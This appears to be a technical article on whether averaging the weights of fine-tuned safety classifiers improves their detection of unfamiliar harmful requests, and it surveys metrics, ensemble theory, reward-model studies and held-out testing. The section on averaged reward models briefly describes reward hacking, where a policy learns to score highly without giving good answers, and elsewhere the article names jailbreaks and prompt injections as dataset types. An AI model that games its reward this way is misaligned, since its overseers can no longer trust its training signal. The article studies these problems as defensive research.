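# Weight averaging of safety classifiers for unfamiliar user requests

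## Request classifiers, averaged weights and changing requests

A safety classifier is a model that scores a user's request to an AI system for harm or misuse. Many papers call it a guard model. It usually runs before the main model begins its answer, so that the operator can block the request, send it to a human reviewer or let it through. Developers typically build one by taking a language model already trained on a broad range of text and fine-tuning it, which means training it further, on example requests labeled harmful or harmless.

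Request classifiers tend to lose accuracy on requests unlike their training data. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the guard model Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91% of prompts from public benchmarks but 34% of 145 new ones. This gap may be partly due to benchmark prompts in its training data. One possible remedy is weight averaging, in which a developer fine-tunes several copies of a classifier and averages their parameters to produce a single model. It is unclear whether this helps on unfamiliar requests. Researchers have merged guard models in several ways, but apparently no published study has averaged repeated fine-tunes of one request classifier and tested the result on requests from entirely unseen sources.

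### From text to verdict

The model card of Astroware's *HaloGuard 1.0-0.8B*, an open-weight request classifier from 2026, includes code for the whole path from text to verdict. One of its examples is a question for a history class about what international inspectors found on the use of chlorine gas in Syria. The code places this text inside a fixed instruction, which sets out the safety policy and 29 categories of harm, and ends with a cue for the verdict. The model then computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The code keeps two of these logits, those for "safe" and "unsafe", and turns them into a probability:

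p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

The code flags a request if p(unsafe) is at least 0.65, the threshold. The history question scores 0.02, so it passes. A second example asks how to make the same gas in order to hurt people in an office; it scores 0.99, so the code flags it. A threshold of 0.65 means that the "unsafe" logit must exceed the "safe" logit by at least about 0.62. Astroware lets the operator change the threshold and decide what happens to a flagged request.

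### Encoders, generative guards and probes

HaloGuard 1.0 is a generative guard, a language model that writes its verdict as text. Sangameswaran, S and Lenin (2026) trained it to produce one of 75 labels, each combining a verdict with a category of harm. Writing the category takes extra computation, but it lets the operator respond differently to different kinds of harm. For instance, the operator can automatically block a request when the verdict is confidently cyber abuse, and send a doubtful case of medical or legal advice to a person.

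An encoder classifier processes the whole request in one pass, without generating text. Each token can draw on the tokens before and after it. The classifier condenses the result into a single vector and multiplies that vector by a small matrix to get one number per class. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, built a classifier of this kind, LeanGuard, on the encoder ModernBERT-large. It has 395 million parameters and three such matrices, one for the request and two for the main model's response. Na trained it on 127,465 labelled conversations. LeanGuard matched a guard model three times its size that writes out a chain of reasoning before each verdict, and used roughly a hundredth of the computation.

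A probe is smaller again, because it borrows most of its work from the model under protection. While that model reads a request, it produces internal vectors, its activations, at every token. A probe is a little classifier on top of them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on activations from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their simplest design takes the activation x_j at each of the n tokens, from one layer in the middle of the model, and computes

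f = (1/n) Σ w·x_j

The probe flags the request if σ(f + b) exceeds the threshold, where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training only has to find the vector w and the number b. The probe the team eventually selected combines tokens in a more elaborate way than taking their mean. It was about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

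### Counting the errors

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 requests with known labels through a classifier at some threshold. The counts below are invented, but they give a recall and false-positive rate close to the 90.5% and 4.3% that Astroware reports for HaloGuard 1.0-0.8B.

| | Flagged | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 36 | 864 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags, here 90/100 or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, 36/900 or 4%. Precision looks at the flagged column instead and gives the share of it that is harmful: 90/126, about 71%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R,

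F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

which comes to about 0.80, or 80 in the notation of most papers. The 864 harmless requests that the classifier allowed do not enter F1 at all.

Lowering a classifier's threshold never reduces recall or the false-positive rate, and raising it never increases either, so choosing a threshold means judging which error is worse. Kramár and colleagues made this judgement explicit by choosing the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Attacks are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate would affect a great many ordinary users.

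Single figures are also hard to compare because they depend on a threshold. A common solution is to compare recall at a fixed false-positive rate. Na found that at a false-positive rate of 1%, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%, even though the two have almost the same average F1. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on the order in which a classifier ranks requests, so rescaling all the scores does not change it. This is useful for judging weight averaging, which can alter the scale of the scores. At one fixed threshold, a change of scale could look like a change in the classifier's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

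### Averaging parameters and averaging scores

Let θ_m stand for the full list of parameters of the m-th fine-tuned model. Weight averaging over M models produces one new model with parameters

θ_avg = (1/M) (θ_1 + θ_2 + … + θ_M)

We call each of the M models an ingredient and the new model the averaged classifier. The ingredients must share an architecture so that every parameter in one has a counterpart in the others. A weighted average replaces the factor 1/M with unequal weights that sum to one. Merging is a broader term for any method of combining models' parameters, and averaging is the simplest such method.

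In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) use the formula with M = 2 to build a companion to HaloGuard 1.0 that screens the main model's responses. They fine-tuned a copy of their base guard on 106,043 further responses aimed at its mistakes, then released the equal average of the copy and the original. F1 over six benchmarks rose from 72.8 for the base guard to 83.6 for the averaged model. This large gain provides little evidence about unfamiliar requests, because the model does not classify requests, its ingredients had deliberately different training data, and the team designed the corrective data partly from errors on the same six benchmarks.

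An output ensemble keeps the M models separate, runs each one on every request and averages their scores. An ensemble of five copies of LeanGuard would need five forward passes per request and close to two billion parameters in memory, while their weight average would need one pass and 395 million parameters. However, an ensemble can combine different kinds of models, such as a probe and a separate classifier, whose parameters cannot be averaged together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combines these two in a system that flags 0.05% of production traffic.

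It would be a mistake to treat weight averaging as a cheap way of computing the ensemble's score. Take a toy network that multiplies its input x by a and then by b. One ingredient has a = 1 and b = 3, the other a = 3 and b = 1. Both give 3x, so an ensemble of them gives 3x as well. The averaged network has a = b = 2 and gives 4x, which neither ingredient does. In a deep network the discrepancy may be negligible or severe, depending on the ingredients. The simple linear probe is an exception: because f + b is linear in w and b, averaging the parameters of several probes on the same activations yields exactly the mean of their values of f + b. (The mean of the scores after σ is still slightly different.)

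An averaged classifier is also different from an average score. Na trained LeanGuard from three random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run, and reports an F1 of 82.90 ± 0.26, which is the mean of the three models' scores. A single model with the mean of their parameters could do better or worse. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 seeds but kept only the probe with the lowest validation loss. Repeated training is thus already ordinary practice, and developers may already be paying much of the cost of producing models to average.

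### Four kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the requests in a classifier's training data and those it classifies later. Let x be a request and y its correct label under the operator's policy.

The most familiar kind of change is in topic or wording. The mix of requests, P(x), changes, while the correct label for any given request, P(y | x), stays the same. A classifier trained on tidy full sentences may receive "kettle full of limescale wat do", or a question about a board game that came out last month. A person would see at once that both are harmless. But Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, found that paraphrases which keep the meaning can still cause large swings in guard models' scores. Length can have the same effect. The simple linear probe of Kramár and colleagues missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of those inside very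 long prompts.

The share of harmful requests, P(y), can also change while harmful and harmless requests each look the same as before. Suppose the classifier from the table serves a school, and exam season brings many more of the usual questions about fractions. The same 100 harmful requests now arrive among 9,900 harmless ones. Recall is still 90% and the false-positive rate still 4%, but the classifier flags 396 harmless requests along with the 90 harmful ones. Precision falls from 71% to 19%, and F1 from 80 to 31. Lenin and colleagues report a real case with the multilingual version of their response guard, which missed 7.5% of unsafe responses and flagged 6.1% of safe ones. Because only 16.6% of the responses were unsafe, it made 1,482 false positives and 360 misses. F1 scores from two sources with different shares of harm are therefore not comparable, even for the same classifier.

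A new policy changes the correct label for a request but not the request itself, so P(y | x) changes. One operator may allow a request for the full lyrics of a pop song, while another treats it as copyright infringement. The Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, gave its guard models a third label, controversial, for cases that are safe under some policies and unsafe under others, and then scored the models twice on public benchmarks. When controversial requests counted as unsafe, the 8-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 68.9 on ToxicChat and 91.4 on Aegis. When they counted as safe, the same model had an F1 of 82.8 on ToxicChat and 76.0 on Aegis. Neither way of counting worked better on both benchmarks because the two use different thresholds for what is unsafe.

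Finally, a classifier may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in new requests. Sangameswaran and colleagues created one by accident. An early version of their training data contained translations of harmful requests but not of harmless ones, so a non-Latin script predicted the harmful label. The resulting classifier flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near-total confidence. The team fixed this by translating the harmless requests too. The error arose because Chinese had appeared only in harmful requests, not because it was unfamiliar, as new wording is.

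Real traffic can combine several of these changes. For example, a service that opens in a new country may face new languages, a different share of harmful requests and local rules about what counts as harm.

A test of weight averaging should measure whether the averaged classifier catches more harmful requests from new sources than its ingredients do at the same false-positive rate. The new requests should come from a held-out source, meaning a dataset or stream of traffic that played no part in training, model selection or the choice of threshold. The labels should follow one policy, and recall should be measured at a fixed false-positive rate so that the share of harmful requests does not distort the comparison. The weakest ingredient is too easy a baseline, and the best in hindsight is too hard because nobody can pick it in advance. Kramár and colleagues note that the best seed on their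 test data was often much better than the one their validation data selected. Fairer baselines are the typical ingredient and the one a developer would have chosen in practice.

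## Why averaging could reduce errors on unfamiliar requests

The argument for weight averaging starts from output ensembles. If several models make partly different mistakes, the mean of their scores tends to be more reliable than a typical model's score. Under some conditions, a weight-averaged model behaves almost like the ensemble, so it should provide much of the same benefit with only one model to run. Researchers developed most of this argument between 2020 and 2024, largely on image classifiers. It is unclear how well the conditions hold for request classifiers.

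### From averaged parameters to averaged scores

Let f(x, θ) be the score that a classifier with parameters θ gives to request x. Close to the averaged parameters θ_avg, a small change in θ changes the score almost linearly, so the score of ingredient m is

f(x, θ_m) = f(x, θ_avg) + g · (θ_m − θ_avg) + e_m

Here g is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each parameter. The remainder e_m is at most proportional to the squared distance between θ_m and θ_avg. Now take the mean over all M ingredients. The differences θ_m − θ_avg sum to zero, because θ_avg is the mean of the θ_m, so the gradient term disappears:

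(1/M) Σ f(x, θ_m) = f(x, θ_avg) + O(Δ²)

where Δ is the distance from θ_avg to the farthest ingredient. The left side is the ensemble's score and the right side is the averaged classifier's score plus an error that grows with the square of the distance. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove this and build their theory of weight averaging on it.

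In the earlier toy network, the gap between the ensemble and the weight average grows with the square of the ingredients' distance from their average. With (a, b) at (1, 3) and (3, 1), the gap was x. If the ingredients are ten times closer to their average, at (1.9, 2.1) and (2.1, 1.9), the ensemble gives 3.99x and the averaged network still gives 4x. The gap is then 0.01x, a hundred times smaller.

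The approximation does not tell a developer which of the two methods makes fewer errors when they differ. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, derived a rough answer for two ingredients mixed in proportions 1 − α and α. If L is the cross-entropy loss, the usual penalty for assigning low probability to the correct label, then

L_average − L_ensemble ≈ ½ α(1 − α) × (−L″ + β² V)

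L″ is the curvature of the averaged model's loss along the line between the ingredients, and β is a constant that rescales the scores to match observed frequencies. If the loss curves upwards like a bowl, L″ is positive and favours the averaged model. V measures how much the ingredients disagree, and it always favours the ensemble. For a classifier with two labels, "safe" and "unsafe", V is the mean over requests of p(1 − p)d², where p is the averaged classifier's probability of "unsafe" and d is the difference between the ingredients' logit margins. So the ensemble's advantage should come mostly from borderline requests on which the ingredients disagree. The approximation tracked the measured differences closely once the team left out models fine-tuned at the highest learning rate.

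In practice, averaging weights and averaging outputs have performed similarly. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the image model CLIP 72 times on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. They tested the results on ImageNet and on five datasets of images from other sources or in other styles. The single model that did best on ImageNet scored 80.4% there and 47.8% on the other five datasets. The output ensemble scored 81.2% and 50.8%, and the plain weight average scored 80.0% and 51.5%. The weight average was slightly worse than the best single model on familiar images but almost four points better on unfamiliar ones.

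### Linear mode connectivity

The Taylor argument applies only when the ingredients' weights are close, and those of separately trained networks usually are not. Toy ingredients (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both compute 4x, but their average, (0, 0), outputs 0 for every x. Deep networks have many such symmetries. For example, two networks can have the same internal features in a different order, so averaging their weights would blend unrelated features.

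Weight averaging can still work at larger distances if the models have linear mode connectivity, which means that the loss stays low at every point on the straight line between their weights. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues studied this property in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). As Wortsman and colleagues recount, they trained pairs of networks on ImageNet from the same random starting point, changing only the order of the data. Averaging the weights of such a pair produced a network that did no better than guessing. But when the two runs shared an early portion of training, averaging their weights did not reduce accuracy.

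Pretraining acts as a long shared portion of this kind. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) compared image models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights with models trained from random weights. The fine-tuned models were close together and lay in the same basin, a connected region of low loss, while the others were farther apart and in different basins. This is probably because fine-tuning makes small adjustments to features the models already share, which seldom reorders them.

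This property tends to hold, but developers have to check for it. Wortsman and colleagues found regions of high error between some fine-tuned models, mainly those trained at high learning rates. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that on language tasks, models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model may end up in a few separate basins.

### Bias, variance, covariance and locality

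Suppose that the averaged classifier does behave like the ensemble. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues then split its expected error on new data into four terms. They use squared error, so take y = 1 for a harmful request and y = 0 for a harmless one, with scores on the same scale. The expectation runs over everything that varies between training runs, such as the order of the data and the learning rate:

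expected error = E[ bias² + (1/M) var + ((M − 1)/M) cov ] + O(Δ̄²)

The bias on a request is its correct label, y, minus the mean score over all possible training runs. If a harmful request in unfamiliar slang (y = 1) gets a mean score of 0.3, the bias is 0.7. Every ingredient has the same expected score, so the average of a hundred ingredients has the same bias as one.

Averaging helps by dividing the variance, the spread of scores between runs, by M. Ramé and colleagues argue that the variance is large on unfamiliar inputs because the training data do little to constrain a model far from the training examples. They prove, under assumptions that suit very wide networks, that the variance grows with a statistical distance between the training inputs and the new ones.

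Covariance measures how much two ingredients' scores vary together. If all the ingredients give identical scores, the covariance equals the variance, the two terms add up to the variance of a single model, and averaging has no benefit. Developers can lower the covariance by making the training runs more different.

The last term, locality, is the expected squared distance between the average and its farthest ingredient. It arises from averaging parameters instead of scores. Training the ingredients very differently lowers the covariance but also tends to move them farther apart, which raises the locality term. Ideally, the ingredients would give different predictions on unfamiliar requests while their parameters stayed close enough to average.

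Different kinds of distribution shift affect different error terms. A change in topic or wording that leaves the correct labels unchanged mainly raises the variance, so averaging should help. A change in the correct labels, or in what a shortcut predicts, raises the bias. In the theory, a request wholly outside the range of the training data can raise both, so averaging might remove only part of the error.

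Experiments on images support the main predictions. Ramé and colleagues trained models on clip art, product pictures and photographs of household objects, then tested them on artworks. Averaging improved more on the individual models when their errors differed more. Models from separate runs made more diverse errors than models saved at different points of one run, and eventually produced a better average. But the average sometimes did worse than the individual models when the team used extreme training settings or gave the runs different starting values for the final layer, which is consistent with the locality term.

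The next test used DomainBed, a collection of five image benchmarks in which each type of image is held out in turn. All model selection used data from the training sources, and the baseline was the run with the best validation accuracy out of 20, so this is close to the fair comparison that a request classifier would need. Accuracy across the benchmarks averaged 64.6% for that single model, 66.8% for the plain average of the 20 runs' weights and 67.1% for the ensemble. With a better starting point for the final layer, the single model reached 65.6%, the weight average 67.6% and the ensemble 67.2%. Weight averaging's gain of about two points is useful but modest, and on the TerraIncognita benchmark it was only 0.6 points in the first setting and 1.0 in the second.

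There is less evidence from text. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, BERT and T5, 32 times on each of four text classification tasks, then averaged the weights of some of the resulting models. Averaging improved on the best single model by 0 to 0.7 points for BERT and 0.1 to 0.8 points for T5. They measured these gains on ordinary validation sets, so the test does not cover unfamiliar text.

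In *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025) averaged checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during a single training run. This takes less compute than averaging separate fine-tunes. On all seven large tasks they tested, including translation and speech recognition, validation scores matched or slightly exceeded those of a well-tuned baseline, and training reached a target score in about 78% of the steps the baseline needed. The results confirm that averaging is safe and mildly helpful under modern training methods. But they provide little evidence on the covariance argument, because checkpoints from one run resemble each other far more than separate fine-tunes do, and the gains were on familiar data.

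### A worked example with eight ingredients

The effect of covariance is easiest to see with a single harmful request. If we measure each ingredient's score from the threshold, a positive score means the ingredient flags the request. Suppose the scores are normally distributed across ingredients with mean +1 and variance 1, and any two ingredients' scores have correlation r. A single ingredient then misses the request when its score is below zero, which is more than one standard deviation below the mean and happens 15.9% of the time.

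The mean score of M ingredients has variance

1/M + ((M − 1)/M) r = r + (1 − r)/M

With M = 8 and r = 0.2, the variance is 0.2 + 0.8/8 = 0.3. The standard deviation is about 0.55, so the threshold is 1.83 standard deviations below the mean and the chance of a miss falls to 3.4%. With r = 0.9, the variance is still 0.91 and the chance of a miss is 14.8%, only slightly lower than with one model.

| Correlation r | Variance with 8 ingredients | Missed with 8 ingredients | Missed with unlimited ingredients |
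|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 14.8% | 14.6% |

The last column shows that training more copies helps little when r is high. At r = 0.9, eight ingredients already provide most of the available improvement, so a developer would do better to look for ways to make the ingredients differ. The same arithmetic applies to false positives. If a harmless request has a mean score of −1, averaging cuts the chance of flagging it from 15.9% to 3.4% when r = 0.2. All these figures assume that the averaged classifier's score equals the mean score and that the mean is on the correct side of the threshold.

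One can treat each score as the sum of a shared part with variance r and a private part with variance 1 − r. The shared part comes from what the ingredients have in common, such as the pretrained model and the training data, and averaging doesn't change it. The private part comes from the individual run, and a developer can measure it by fine-tuning several copies and computing the spread of their scores on each request. The shared part is harder to detect because it shifts every copy's score together, so a request that all eight ingredients misclassify with high confidence looks much like one that they all classify correctly with high confidence.

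There are reasons to expect a fairly high r. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang found that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights make similar mistakes, so the shared start that makes averaging possible also limits its benefit. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) studies reward models, which score an AI system's answers. It reports that reward models which agree on familiar data often disagree after a distribution shift, in which case averaging could reduce their errors. But it also reports that sharing pretraining data limits the models' diversity, and that ensembles still fail when every member has similar error patterns.

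The part of the error that is specific to each model may not be negligible for request classifiers either. Kramár and colleagues trained probes with 100 different random seeds, and the probes' performance on test data varied noticeably, although looking at the best of 100 exaggerates the spread.

### Diluting different shortcuts

Correlation measures how much the averaged models err together, but not what they get wrong. In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) explain the benefit of averaging more specifically, in terms of shortcuts. They noticed that averaging a pretrained image model with its fine-tuned version produced a model that correctly classified many images both had misclassified.

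Their example uses pictures of dogs, cows and camels. In the training pictures, the cows stand on grass and the camels have brown fur. One model has learned to use shape and background, and the other has learned to use shape and fur. Both models then classify a picture of a brown dog on grass. The first gives scores of 0.4 for dog, 0.6 for cow and 0 for camel, and the second gives 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Both are wrong, but their mean scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so dog wins. Shape supports the right answer in both models, while background and fur support different wrong answers.

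In the theory behind this picture, a model chooses the class that the largest number of its features point to. Suppose each model uses two features that always indicate the correct class and three shortcuts. In new data, each shortcut points to a given wrong class with probability p/3, where p measures the size of the shift. A single model chooses that class outright only if all three shortcuts point to it. If two models have no features in common, their ensemble has four reliable features and six shortcuts, so at least five shortcuts must point to the same wrong class. At p = 0.9, a single model chooses a given wrong class outright 2.7% of the time, and the ensemble does so 1.1% of the time.

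Lin and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits surrounded by 32 coloured patches. Each patch predicted the digit in training but became unreliable in testing. Under the mildest shift between training and testing, two networks scored 71.1% and 71.8%, and their output ensemble scored 78.6%. Under the most severe shift, the networks scored 26.0% and 26.6%, and the ensemble scored 29.3%. When there was only one coloured shortcut, both networks learned it and the ensemble gained little.

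The animal example needs at least three classes, so it does not carry over directly to a safety classifier. Suppose a user asks a harmless question about how to smoke out a wasps' nest before a barbecue. One classifier reacts to the phrase "smoke out" and scores the question 0.6 above the threshold. Another has learned to associate long requests with harm and scores this short one 1.6 below. The mean is 0.5 below the threshold, so the ensemble allows the question. If the question were long and rambling, both classifiers might score it above the threshold, putting the mean above it too. When an ensemble averages a single harm score, a confident correct score can outweigh a mistaken one, but averaging cannot correct an error that all the classifiers make. Averaging guards that pick from many labels, such as HaloGuard 1.0, could in principle correct such an error, but not if the operator reads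 only the "safe" and "unsafe" logits.

In this simplified theory, weight averaging dilutes private shortcuts even more than an ensemble does. When two ingredients are combined, a feature that both have learned keeps its full strength under either method. A feature that only one has learned keeps half its strength in the ensemble and a quarter in the weight average, because averaging halves it in the layer that extracts the feature and again in the layer that uses it.

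*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024), a study of averaged reward models, extended this calculation to many ingredients and two classes, the case that matters for a harm score. The calculation assumes that features do not interact and that each run learns a feature completely or not at all. If a fraction p_j of runs learn feature j, its strength is proportional to p_j in a large ensemble and to p_j² in a large weight average. A feature learned by nine runs in ten is therefore 9 times as strong as a feature learned by one in ten in the ensemble, and 81 times as strong in the weight average. This could explain why weight averages have often done slightly better than ensembles on shifted data.

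However, a feature can be unreliable even if every run learns it. In Sangameswaran and colleagues' early training data, text in non-Latin script was always harmful. If they had averaged several classifiers trained on that data, every classifier would probably have learned to use script as a shortcut, and the average would have kept that shortcut.

### Reward models with corrupted labels

*WARM* is also one of the closest experimental precedents for averaging safety classifiers, since its models score text and its ingredients are repeated fine-tunes on the same data. A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score r(x, y). Developers train it on pairs of answers, one of which a rater preferred, by minimising

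−log σ( r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, other answer) )

They then use the scores to train a language model, known in this role as the policy. As the policy changes, its answers become less like those the reward model has learned from. The policy may also learn to give answers that score highly without being good, which is called reward hacking.

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues fine-tuned several reward models to score summaries, starting from one small pretrained model. The runs used different data orders and slightly different learning rates and dropout rates (dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training). Some also started from different checkpoints of an earlier stage of training. The summaries in the training data came from versions of GPT-3, and a larger Google model, PaLM-L, generated the preference labels. To test the reward models under a distribution shift, the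 team used 92,000 pairs of summaries written by other models.

With clean labels, two-model weight averages were about as accurate on the new summaries as two-model ensembles, and more accurate than the individual models they combined. All the accuracies were within about one percentage point of each other.

The team then swapped 25% of the training labels. On the training pairs with swapped labels, weight averages reproduced the wrong answer much less often than ensembles did. Weight averages were slightly worse on the correctly labelled training pairs, equal or slightly better on new pairs of the familiar kind, and better on summaries from other models, though again by less than about one point. This may be because each run memorises the bad labels through its own combination of features, and weight averaging suppresses features that few runs share.

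The headline result is larger and comes from a test in which a policy trained with an averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with the best single reward model. Small differences in a reward model can add up over thousands of training steps, so this figure is better evidence of resistance to reward hacking than of accuracy. PaLM-L judged the comparisons and had also supplied the training preferences. The team ranked the candidate reward models by accuracy on the shifted summaries, so those summaries were not strictly held out, though the single-model baseline had the same advantage. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed reward hacking but did not improve the best policy, perhaps because the extra four were weaker.

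The corrupted-label test is relevant to safety classifiers because harm labels are noisy too. Annotators get tired, misread slang and disagree about borderline requests. If these mistakes are scattered, different fine-tunes may memorise them in different ways and averaging could help, much as it did in *WARM*. But if the disagreement is systematic, for example because one group of annotators marks every question about lock-picking as harmful, every fine-tune can learn that rule and averaging would preserve it. The different standards of ToxicChat and Aegis, which pulled Qwen3Guard's F1 in opposite directions, look more like systematic disagreement.

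Reward models also differ from request classifiers in ways that make it risky to transfer the numbers. A reward model only has to rank two answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score would change none of its choices, but the same change could make a request classifier flag everything. Accuracy on pairs therefore does not measure false positives at a fixed threshold, or whether the scores of a coding question and a medical question are comparable. *WARM* also tested a shift from one set of machine-written summaries to another, while a request classifier must handle new users, new topics and a small, variable share of harmful requests.

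In its summary of the literature, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that ensembles and weight-averaged reward models are more robust under distribution shift but still have exploitable blind spots.

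## How to test a classifier on requests unlike its training data

To find out whether averaging helps on unfamiliar requests, a developer has to keep some requests unfamiliar until the final test. The procedure has four steps:

1. Remove near-duplicates within and across datasets.
2. Hold out whole sources, and use only the remaining ones to train and select models.
3. Set each model's threshold on familiar data, meaning requests from the training sources that the model has not trained on.
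4. Keep that threshold, and measure recall and the false-positive rate on each held-out source separately.

The held-out sources should include both harmful and harmless requests. If a source has only harmful ones, a classifier that flags everything gets a perfect score on it.

### Removing near-duplicates

Safety datasets can contain many near-copies of the same request. *Intent Laundering* (2026) examined AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, and found that over 45% are near-identical to others in the set. If a developer trains a classifier on a random 80% of such a dataset and tests it on the rest, a test request with one near-copy has about an 80% chance of having that copy in the training data, so the test partly measures memorization.

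One way to find copies is to look for long runs of shared words. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) found no run of ten or more words shared by its training data and test benchmarks. This method misses paraphrases, such as "how do I get into a locked car" and "ways to open a car door without the key". An embedding model, which turns each text into a vector so that similar texts have similar vectors, can catch many paraphrases. *StepGuard* (2026) used one to find the closest training example to each test example, and at least 99.7% of the similarities were below 0.90. But there is no natural cut-off for similarity, and a strict one would also remove different requests on the same topic.

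Developers who check their own data sometimes find a lot of overlap between their test and training sets. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (*HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, 2026) report that 21.3% of the prompts they used from the Aegis-2.0 benchmark overlapped with their guard model's training data, as did at least 27.1% of a Russian test set they had assembled. They rescored their guard without the overlapping items. Their scan compared only texts in the same language, so it could have missed translated copies.

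### Why a random split does not test distribution shift

The usual test sets aside a random sample of the available requests. Apart from chance differences, the training and test portions then have the same topics, writing styles and share of harmful requests. The same superficial features also predict whether a request is harmful in both portions. Suppose the harmless examples include thousands of office emails and the harmful ones include thousands of role-play prompts. A classifier could learn that text with a subject line is harmless and that text about two fictional chatbots is harmful. Both rules would do well on the test portion, because it contains similar emails and role-plays, but they would fail on a new source with threatening emails or innocent role-play. A larger random test set would only measure performance on the familiar mixture more precisely.

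In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), one classifier had an F1 of 93.1 in the ordinary test but 79.1 on the HarmBench dataset when trained only on Aegis.

### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) is the most thorough study of this problem. It uses 18 datasets with about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. Only AdvBench and HarmBench consist of plain harmful requests. Most of the other malicious samples are jailbreaks, which disguise a request to get past a model's safety training, or prompt injections, which try to override the system's instructions, often from inside an email or document. The harmless samples include ordinary instructions and emails from the energy company Enron.

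Fomin merged two closely related datasets, leaving 17. For each dataset, Fomin trained a classifier on the other 16 and tested it on the one left out. Most of the classifiers were linear probes on a language model's activations. For comparison, Fomin ran five-fold cross-validation, which splits the pooled data randomly into five parts, trains a classifier on four of them, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing.

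The main measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious sample scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 under leave-one-dataset-out testing, so the share of pairs the classifier ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, the gap in AUC between the two tests ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

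Six of the datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could also compare accuracy on familiar and held-out sources one dataset at a time:

| Dataset | Accuracy when the source was in training | Accuracy when the source was held out |
|---|---|---|
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |

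The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences mean little, but the large ones would matter in practice. For example, the false-positive rate on the Enron emails, which are all harmless, rose from 0.8% to 17.4%.

There are two reasons to be careful with the headline gap. Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, which makes it unusually easy to predict the label from the source. However, five of the datasets with a real mixture of labels still had an average gap of 12.5 points, so this does not explain the result. The pooled AUC also combines scores from 17 separately trained classifiers. If their scales differ, some pairs of samples will be ranked in the wrong order even though each classifier ranks its own samples well.

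Leave-one-dataset-out testing can also be too easy, because the remaining datasets may resemble the one left out. When Fomin held out all the plain harmful requests together, instead of AdvBench and HarmBench one at a time, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. This is probably the most relevant figure for request classifiers. It suggests that developers should hold out related sources as a group. Fomin also notes that holding out datasets does not measure robustness to attackers who adapt to the classifier, which requires adaptive testing.

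### Fomin's shortcut analysis

To see whether the probes could be using shortcuts, Fomin trained another classifier to guess which dataset a sample came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. This shows that the source was easy to identify, but not that the probes used it.

Fomin then looked at individual features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Let w_j be the weight that a probe gives to feature j after training on all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) its weight after training without dataset i. The feature's retention is

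r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j

For example, if a feature's weight is 2.0 with all the datasets but 0.3 when one of them is missing, its retention is 0.15, and most of its apparent value came from that one dataset. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this standard, 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 44% for Gemma-3-27B. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and the Llama figure would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

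Eight of the 14 shortcuts were active about as often on harmless samples as on malicious ones. The other six were active much more often on malicious samples, so a developer who only checked how well each feature separated the labels would have kept them. One of those six lost 97% of its weight when Fomin removed one dataset.

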